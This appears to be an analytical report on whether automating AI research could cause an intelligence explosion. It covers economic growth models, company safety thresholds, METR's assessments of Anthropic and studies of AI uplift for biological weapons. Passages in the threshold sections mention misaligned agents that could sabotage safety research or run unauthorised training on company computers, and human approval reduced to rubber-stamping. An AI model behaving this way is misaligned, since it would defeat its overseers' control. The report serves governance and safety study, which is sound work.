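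While people do the research, E rises only when companies hire more of them. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. Replacing E with S makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. The table shows a case on each side of 1, assuming the first doubling of S takes six months.

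| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Change in the growth rate each time S doubles | +7% | −7% |
| Length of the second doubling | 5.6 months | 6.4 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |

With r at 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that the model, taken literally, fits infinitely many into seven and a half years. With r at 0.8, growth gradually slows. Yet the second doubling differs by less than a month between the two cases.

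Full automation could also cause a large jump in speed whatever the value of r. If it multiplied research effort a hundredfold overnight and λ were 0.4, software would improve 6.3 times as fast as before. Growth would then slow with every doubling, but it wouldn't return to its old rate until software had become 100 million times as efficient, and it would probably reach other limits first.

The model makes several strong assumptions. It keeps λ and β constant however good the software becomes, sets no limit on software efficiency, and leaves out the chips researchers need for experiments. It also treats the quality and quantity of research as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds one implication of this implausible, namely that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led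 the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but researchers can estimate their ratio, r, from history. If software improves at a steady percentage rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just offsetting the extra difficulty. r then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If companies doubled their research effort every 12 months and software efficiency doubled every 9 months, r would be 1.33.

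Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They measured software progress by how much less computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and found that the pace varied widely. The efficiency of running image-recognition systems doubled every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, while the efficiency of training systems to play the video game Dota doubled every 25 days. Among computer algorithms in general, nearly half of the classes studied hardly improved over several decades.

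For language models, Eth and Davidson had estimates of eight months for training and about four months for running the models. They considered the first too slow because it left out improvements made after the main training run, and the second too fast because it also reflected cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on six months. Comparing rates of this kind with growth in the number of researchers, they concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which puts r above 1.

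Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4 and lists it alongside earlier and later estimates, including one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
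| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The estimates are also less independent than they look, since Davidson and Houlden acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on 2024 work by Besiroglu and colleagues. Published figures for the rate of efficiency progress, the numerator of the ratio, differ by a factor of ten, according to Tadepalli.

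Past progress may also lead us to overestimate what better software could achieve by itself. While researchers were improving AI software, companies were multiplying the computing power used to train the largest models by four or five every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms for initial training raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. Some improvements evidently help only when more computing power is available. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers might keep finding better algorithms but gain much less from each.

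### Whether research would run short of chips

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on whether thinking and experiments are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, as gas heating can replace electric heating. They are complements if each is of little use without the other. For example, a bus company with all its buses already on the road can't run more of them by hiring more drivers.

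Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero when one input cannot replace the other at all, as with the buses, and above 1 when the two are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies if AI matches human researchers and the number of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually cancels the benefit of extra AI researchers, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then already set off an explosion.

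In the borderline case where σ is exactly 1, more AI researchers always help, but by less than they would if research didn't also depend on chips. If thinking contributes half of research output and chips the other half, λ is effectively halved. In the earlier example, where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r then falls from 1.2 to 0.6, so growth slows instead of exploding.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying much more computing per researcher, that suggests the two are substitutes. By this method, they estimated σ at 2.58, well within the range where runaway growth is possible.

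They then re-estimated σ on the assumption that research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the best current models, since an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each calculation became cheaper. The new estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing.

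The same 27 data points therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on a modelling choice that the data cannot settle. The data are also weak because Whitfill and Wu, lacking better figures, assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

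Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. They make the same argument about training runs, which might otherwise delay each new generation of models by months. But this reply is much weaker if researchers must experiment at close to full size. A company that can train more efficiently will usually build a more capable model with the same chips, and an experiment on that model takes as many chips as before.

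AI researchers might instead learn more from small experiments. Someone who can predict a large model's behavior from a test one-thousandth its size can run a thousand tests in place of one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI systems would have to keep getting better at such predictions as they improved.

The supply of chips can also grow. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which companies spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model, where it can help sustain an acceleration that software could not sustain alone. But they expect it to run more slowly than the software loop.

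### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the current strength of the feedback loop. They assume that doubling research effort roughly doubles the efficiency of algorithms, since both have been tripling each year. On past trends, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to at least double research effort, which they calculate would require each point to raise it by about 15%.

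The best Claude model in their comparison scored 16 points higher than one released in February 2025, when the evidence that AI made engineers more productive was still inconclusive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Even if that is accurate, productivity rose by only 9% per point, so the economists conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough". They also think that the engineers' figure is probably too high, and that research output rises by less than engineers' productivity because it depends on other inputs too.

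This conclusion is fragile, however. The same paper lists estimates of algorithmic improvement as high as tenfold a year across all the software involved. Replacing the threefold improvement with that figure alone lowers the requirement from 15% per point to about 7%, so the loop would already be above its threshold. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which the loop appears to have been getting stronger. Writing for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

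The loop may also be strong for some improvements and weak for others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples up to a certain height. On a neglected tree, the robot quickly picks many apples, then finds few more until somebody builds a taller robot. A burst of progress when companies first use agents for research would therefore be poor evidence that growth could sustain itself.

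METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already found many of the easy improvements, making training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, starting from a record set in March 2026, made only small further contributions. The test was demanding, since METR estimated that each additional 1% of speed took a human expert about 16 hours, most of them spent on ideas that failed.

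Even a self-sustaining loop might produce systems that excel mainly at improving algorithms, where success is easy to check, as it is in much of coding and mathematics. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They add that a very good narrow system might still discover a method that speeds up everything else.

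Other researchers think the possibility already calls for government action. On 28 September 2026, 22 of them, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper on it. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their case. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions, since companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. The 22 researchers believe preliminary evidence suggests this could compress years of progress into months or less, despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

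The researchers calling for state control before a possible "intelligence explosion" do not claim that automated AI research will cause one. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they accept that limited hardware, the difficulty of full automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. Their disagreement with the economists is therefore mostly about what to do under uncertainty. A feedback loop that is too weak to cause runaway growth today may strengthen, and a government that waits for proof might have only months to respond.

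### Whether the last human's departure matters

Good's machine did all the design work itself, and many later writers also start from the point at which AI can do every research task. But companies are automating research gradually, and the tasks people still do become the bottleneck. If people still have to do 10% of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. The table compares AI that does its share instantly with AI that does it 100 times as fast as people.

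| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if AI works instantly | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 91 |
| 100% | no limit | 100 |

Only the middle column shows a break at full automation, and it assumes that AI works instantly, which no real AI does. In the right-hand column, removing the last human raises the speed-up from 91 to 100. Most of the acceleration has happened by then, so a rule that took effect only when the last human left would come too late to prevent it.

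The tenfold limit assumes that no amount of automated work can replace the human part. Tadepalli's model allows some substitution. If AI could run a million experiments, researchers might need less judgement about which ones to run. With his central value for σ between research tasks, 0.61, the limit at 90% automation is about 370-fold rather than tenfold. The actual speed-up would be smaller, because reaching that limit would require unlimited AI labour, but the difference shows that the speed-up depends only loosely on the share of work automated.

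Tadepalli also shows that growth can run away even if AI never automates every task, provided two things happen fast enough. The software must become more efficient, so that the same chips supply more AI labour, and the share of tasks that only people can do must keep shrinking. Without the second, the human tasks would limit growth, and without the first, a fixed amount of AI labour would be spread over more and more tasks. He expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1, and estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks.

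Growth ran away in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of runaway growth, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Growth ran away in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so if Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate is right, growth could fizzle out even where both conditions hold.

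*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different mathematical model, in which growth need not become self-sustaining at any particular level of AI capability. So automated research may well shift to self-sustaining growth at some point, but neither a capability test nor a count of the remaining human researchers would reliably locate that point.

Full automation could still bring a sudden jump in research speed if the last tasks took much longer to automate than the rest. Suppose AI became 1,000 times as fast as people at everything except choosing good research questions, which it remained unable to do for several years. If choosing questions made up 10% of the work, research would go about ten times as fast as it does without AI. If AI then learned to choose questions equally quickly, research would go 1,000 times as fast. The size of the jump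 therefore depends on how fast AI already is at the other tasks when the last one is automated.

Tadepalli's figures suggest that automation would proceed more smoothly. He assumes that AI masters research tasks in order of length, and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. Going from 90% to 99% automation would then take about two and a half doublings, or 11 months at the pace he uses. That is gradual compared with a jump at a single model release, but fast compared with how governments usually act. The estimate would fail if some short tasks, such as judging which result to trust, proved harder to automate than long ones.

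Removing the last human from AI research might matter more for control than for speed. If the only remaining human task is to approve large experiments, removing it would barely speed up the research, but no human could then refuse an experiment. Loss of human oversight is one of the main dangers that the 22 researchers describe. InfoCom reports that their proposals include monitoring high-stakes experiments, with the power to stop them, and limiting how fast capabilities may grow. A limit on pace would apply whether growth came from a self-sustaining loop or from companies buying more chips, so regulators could enforce it without knowing r or how many people still worked in the laboratory. But they would have to choose the permitted pace, because none of these models gives a speed at which progress becomes dangerous.

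## Automated AI research: how companies define and measure the line

AI companies' safety policies require stronger safeguards once automated research reaches certain levels. The companies have had to choose figures for these levels even though economists' models don't give a speed at which AI progress becomes dangerous. Some figures refer to how fast AI improves, others to how many researchers AI could replace or how much it helps each of them.

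### Where each company puts its number

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach Anthropic's threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace at which its models improve. The doubling counts only if automation, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

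The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development.

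Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches one level if it makes AI progress substantially faster, for instance twice as fast as between 2020 and 2024. It reaches another if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's concern that faster progress could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

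| Company | What the line measures | Figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff replaced | All researchers and engineers | Cost of human staff |
| Anthropic | Speed of progress | 2 times, over a year | Progress without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI (High) | Help per researcher | One mid-career engineer | 2024 |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Speed of progress | 5 times, for several months | 2024 |
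| Google DeepMind | Speed of progress | 2 times, as an example | 2020–2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Staff replaced | Any one team | Cost of human staff |

A company whose progress tripled because of AI would have crossed Anthropic's line but would still be well short of OpenAI's Critical level. The choice of baseline matters as much as the multiple. Epoch AI found that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so doubling the 2020–2024 rate is much easier than doubling the recent one. To guard against too low a baseline, Anthropic also compares its pace with the fastest extended progress it has seen without AI's help.

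None of these figures marks the point where runaway growth would begin (r = 1 in the economists' models). Anthropic's requirement that the trend should lead to greater acceleration comes closest, but it depends on a forecast and has no numerical threshold.

OpenAI's wording may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that the framework has no criterion for a "superhuman" research scientist, although narrow systems already outperform people at some tasks. It also notes that when OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, it used outside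 evaluators for every risk category except self-improvement.

### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

Anthropic has come close to its own line. In August 2026, it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic, in a private version of the document, put its central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

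METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

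On 5 November METR published a wider assessment, based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The threshold of 2 lies well inside the interval, so METR could not establish which side of the line Anthropic was on, even with unusual access for an outside evaluator.

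The result also depends on which models the evaluator can see. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the evaluator includes models that Anthropic had not released, so a government relying on public releases would have learned of it late.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling, and the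 card assessed only one model.

A threshold that allows for forecasts can give earlier warning than one based on benchmark scores, which reflect research that has already happened. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the filing gives neither the expected size of the acceleration nor its date, and that forecasts for future models are among the material METR could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

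Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. If he is right, full public verification would worsen the danger the threshold addresses, and the public has to rely on an evaluator's word.

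The response was also less definite than a bright line requires. Anthropic's plans for this level included recording all critical development activity and using AI to look for threats from employees and AI systems, but it had not committed to stop. When it announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". An earlier version of the filing had raised the possibility of changing the policy to preserve human control over development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

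### What the measurements count

Companies publish several other measures of automated research, and the results vary widely. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development on models, up from under 1% six months earlier, Mint reported. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

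METR also asked Anthropic's staff how much AI helped them, and those using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Anthropic's figures for code. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs, reproduces OpenAI's chart of spending on AI per researcher.

| Measurement | Result | What it counts |
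|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark scores | Rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | Success on well-specified tasks |
| Research that Claude leads | 26% | Work that Claude mostly does itself, under supervision |
| Staff reports at Anthropic | 12 times as productive | People's impressions of their own work |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times as much as in early 2023 | Lines of code, whatever their value |
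| AI spending per researcher at OpenAI | About $600 a day, from near zero in February | Use of AI, whatever comes of it |

These figures can all be accurate at once. If Claude did its 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps with the other 74%, so the total effect could be larger. A twelvefold gain in productivity is compatible with progress only 1.9 times as fast if AI speeds up about half of the work that progress requires. The other half might include waiting for experiments to finish. A rule would have to specify the measure as well as the number, because AI would be far past a threshold of 2 on one measure and still below it on another.

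Staff reports are especially weak evidence. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that models could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A company that watches only for a model able to replace its researchers could miss a large speed-up from models that help them.

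In September, OpenAI claimed a different sort of milestone, an automated "research intern". It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the tasks, and choosing them well may be the harder part of research. A system could also complete every step of such a task without producing research that experts would accept.

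### What would happen if everyone were dismissed

A writer for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence uses a thought experiment to define full automation of AI research. The milestone is reached once the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. The writer calls the figure "pretty arbitrary" and notes that a smaller one would make the milestone more extreme and a larger one less so. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast time until it arrives.

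The same writer describes three milestones that do not need an arbitrary percentage.

- **Adequacy.** AI could make at least some progress without any people. In every major sector of the economy, removing all the people has always stopped output entirely, so this would be unprecedented.
- **Parity.** Removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people.
- **Supremacy.** Removing the people would speed progress up, because they only get in the way. Chess has already reached this point.

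Each of these milestones is a natural place for a line mathematically, because a loss falls below 100%, two losses become equal, or a loss turns into a gain. But no company will dismiss its researchers to test whether it has reached one. The writer thought that adequacy was very close and might already have passed unnoticed, since nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it. A company at adequacy might also progress so slowly without people that little danger would follow. Adequacy has the cleanest definition of the three, but it is hard to observe and may come well before AI systems can accelerate research by themselves.

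### Approval and degrees of self-improvement

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 also proposed a line based on people's role instead of their productivity. It would forbid any AI system to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. The difficulty is that a person could remain formally in charge but approve everything.

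Suppose a rule requires one engineer to approve every change to a model, and AI agents propose 400 changes a day. In an eight-hour day, the engineer has 72 seconds for each. If the engineer signs off on every change, the company complies with the rule, but research proceeds almost as fast as it would without the engineer. A stricter rule could require people to understand each change, but inspectors would then have to judge how well they understood it, and it would no longer be obvious whether the company had crossed the line.

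A waiting period avoids this problem because it works even if nobody reviews anything carefully. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If a company would otherwise put a new model to work on its successor every six weeks, and made no useful progress during the wait, 14 days would lengthen each cycle by a third and 60 days would more than double it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include such speed limits. The length of the wait is as arbitrary as any other threshold, but anyone with the company's records can count the days.

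Another objection to forbidding self-improvement is that it has been going on for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that self-improving computer systems, such as programs that imitate evolution, have existed for decades. He thinks it is much harder for AI to conduct the research needed to build more powerful successors, improve its own hardware and test the results in the real world.

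Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" just as loosely. Some apply it whenever AI helps improve models, and others only when AI does so fully autonomously. A ban using the broad definition would cover every major developer's current work, but one using the narrow definition would permit anything short of full autonomy, including a process in which a human approves each step without reading it.

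In a paper posted on 10 September 2026, researchers in China tried to order these degrees into five levels on the way to "the last AI built by humans". At the lowest level, people largely direct development. At higher levels, AI systems identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and at the highest they improve the way they improve themselves. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford observed that the paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model that humans built.

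The top level differs in kind from the others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that retain useful changes from those that also revise the process that produces those changes. But the lower levels include ordinary software. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) places its own system, which refines skills for robots, at the first three of the five levels. A line at the third level could therefore include a robot that learns to do its job more efficiently, while a line at the fifth would exclude systems that do most AI research in the way people taught them.

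### The case for thresholds as deadlines

Clymer and colleagues argue for setting thresholds even if automation is gradual. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. They say competition will push companies to hand most research to AI agents, and that people may then lose track of how their own systems work. Misaligned agents could sabotage safety research or use the company's computers for unauthorised training runs. If AI improved rapidly, safety measures and governments might also fail to keep up.

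The paper proposes two thresholds. A company reaches one of them when going without AI agents would reduce its research productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would. By then, the company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power.

The other is the point at which agents could rapidly bring AI to catastrophic capabilities, for instance within a year. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophic capabilities as enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. To meet the threshold, the agents would have to do this with less than 100 times the computing power of a current frontier training run, and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues say that before this point, companies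 should tell their governments promptly about new catastrophic risks and protect their software against well-resourced thieves, including their own AI systems. They accept that AI may never reach this threshold.

The layoff test is more precise than most company policies but still hard to apply. Based on METR's findings, removing AI would slow Anthropic's progress by roughly 24% to 47%, if AI accounts for between half and all of the company's extra speed. In the economists' model of innovation, halving research effort slows progress by 24% to 34% if λ, the exponent on research effort, is between 0.4 and 0.6. The ranges overlap, so Anthropic may or may not have reached the threshold.

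This uncertainty matters less if the thresholds are used as intended. Clymer and colleagues call them "communication tools, not triggers for action", and describe the point at which agents have strong research abilities as a natural deadline for preparing safeguards. They argue that most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare, so companies should start long before they can tell exactly when a threshold will arrive. An approximate deadline can still be useful. But a company that misses it faces no automatic consequence, and a rival has no clear moment to object.

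### The specification problem

Researchers inside and outside the leading companies take the danger of automated AI research seriously but disagree about drawing lines. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because they thought it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. The sample was not random (182 people were invited, and some participants came through personal contacts), so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

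Field and colleagues use the term "specification problem" for the way a line tracks the underlying risk less closely as it becomes more concrete. The worry behind Anthropic's threshold, for example, is that AI research will outrun people's ability to control it. The threshold itself, "AI doubles the pace of progress," is more definite, but control might fail at a lower pace or survive a higher one. An evaluator can measure the pace by the slope of a benchmark index, but the index leaves out abilities that its tests don't cover. A score on a single test would be completely clear, but a developer could reach that score without speeding up research, or speed up research while staying below it.

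Developers' incentives can widen the gap. If a rule applied once Claude led half of Anthropic's research, the company could stay below the line by dividing human work into more tasks, or by having people give instructions more often. It might do this without intending to evade the rule, because someone has to decide what counts as a task. The vague version is harder to evade this way, but it gives the company more room to argue that it has not crossed the line.

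Some participants preferred milestones they could at least track. One suggested the point at which models can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, because he could use the trend in time horizons to "put it on a calendar". A later proposal would halt development at a time horizon of two months. Time horizons are easier to measure than loss of control, but they don't account for how closely people supervise the work or how much computing power the agents have.

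Verification was another concern. A researcher at a frontier company expected it to be "a nightmare". Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, where outsiders would have trouble seeing them. Participants also worried about timing. One thought any capability threshold chosen now might prove harmless when AI reached it, and would then look "pretty silly". Another warned that a line drawn too late would be useless when people needed it.

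Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, to fixed thresholds. Governments could then respond to what they learned instead of committing to a number. Rules could change with the technology, but a government that had not agreed on a response beforehand would have to negotiate one while the research was accelerating.

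## Help with biological and chemical weapons

For biological and chemical weapons, companies draw their lines at uplift, meaning how much an AI system helps people who are trying to make or use one. An AI system cannot make such a weapon by itself. People have to plan the work, obtain materials, succeed in a laboratory and use the weapon. Researchers therefore measure uplift by comparing how people with and without AI perform on the same tasks.

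Uplift might have natural breaks between written knowledge and hands-on skill, between novices and trained users, between help with single steps and help with the whole process, and between known weapons and novel ones.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, such as how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy. People acquire it by practice and find it hard to put into words. If AI could supply only what fits in a written answer, the need for tacit knowledge would be a barrier, and the point at which AI overcame it would be a natural place to draw a line.

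In written tests, the uplift is already large. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts working without AI for four of the eight sets of problems, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of those four.

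Britain's AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. AI multiplied their odds of writing a feasible one by 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance itself rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, multiplying their odds by 4.7 would raise the figure to 54%, which is 2.7 times as many. Transformer reported that AI made success almost five times more likely, which would be roughly right only if success were rare.

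The advantage almost disappeared in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, while the other had only the internet. Both groups worked without instruction for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model laboratory virus production, using a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

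With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the model gave about an 85% probability that AI helped.

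### Why both results can be true

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the AI Security Institute's result and Hong's laboratory trial. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks in Hong's trial by 4.7, about 19 people in the AI group would have succeeded instead of four. A better explanation is that the two studies measured different things. The institute's participants had to write a plan, which graders scored, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of the plans worked. Hong's participants had to carry out the work themselves.

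AI helped less with carrying out the work for several reasons. The models often gave wrong technical details on one of the harder tasks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known enough to notice. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models had no pictures of what was going wrong at their benches. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

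According to Transformer, the AI Security Institute has also found in internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes such work as previously out of reach for non-experts. Hong's trial suggests caution in reading these claims, because about as many of its novices succeeded without AI as with it.

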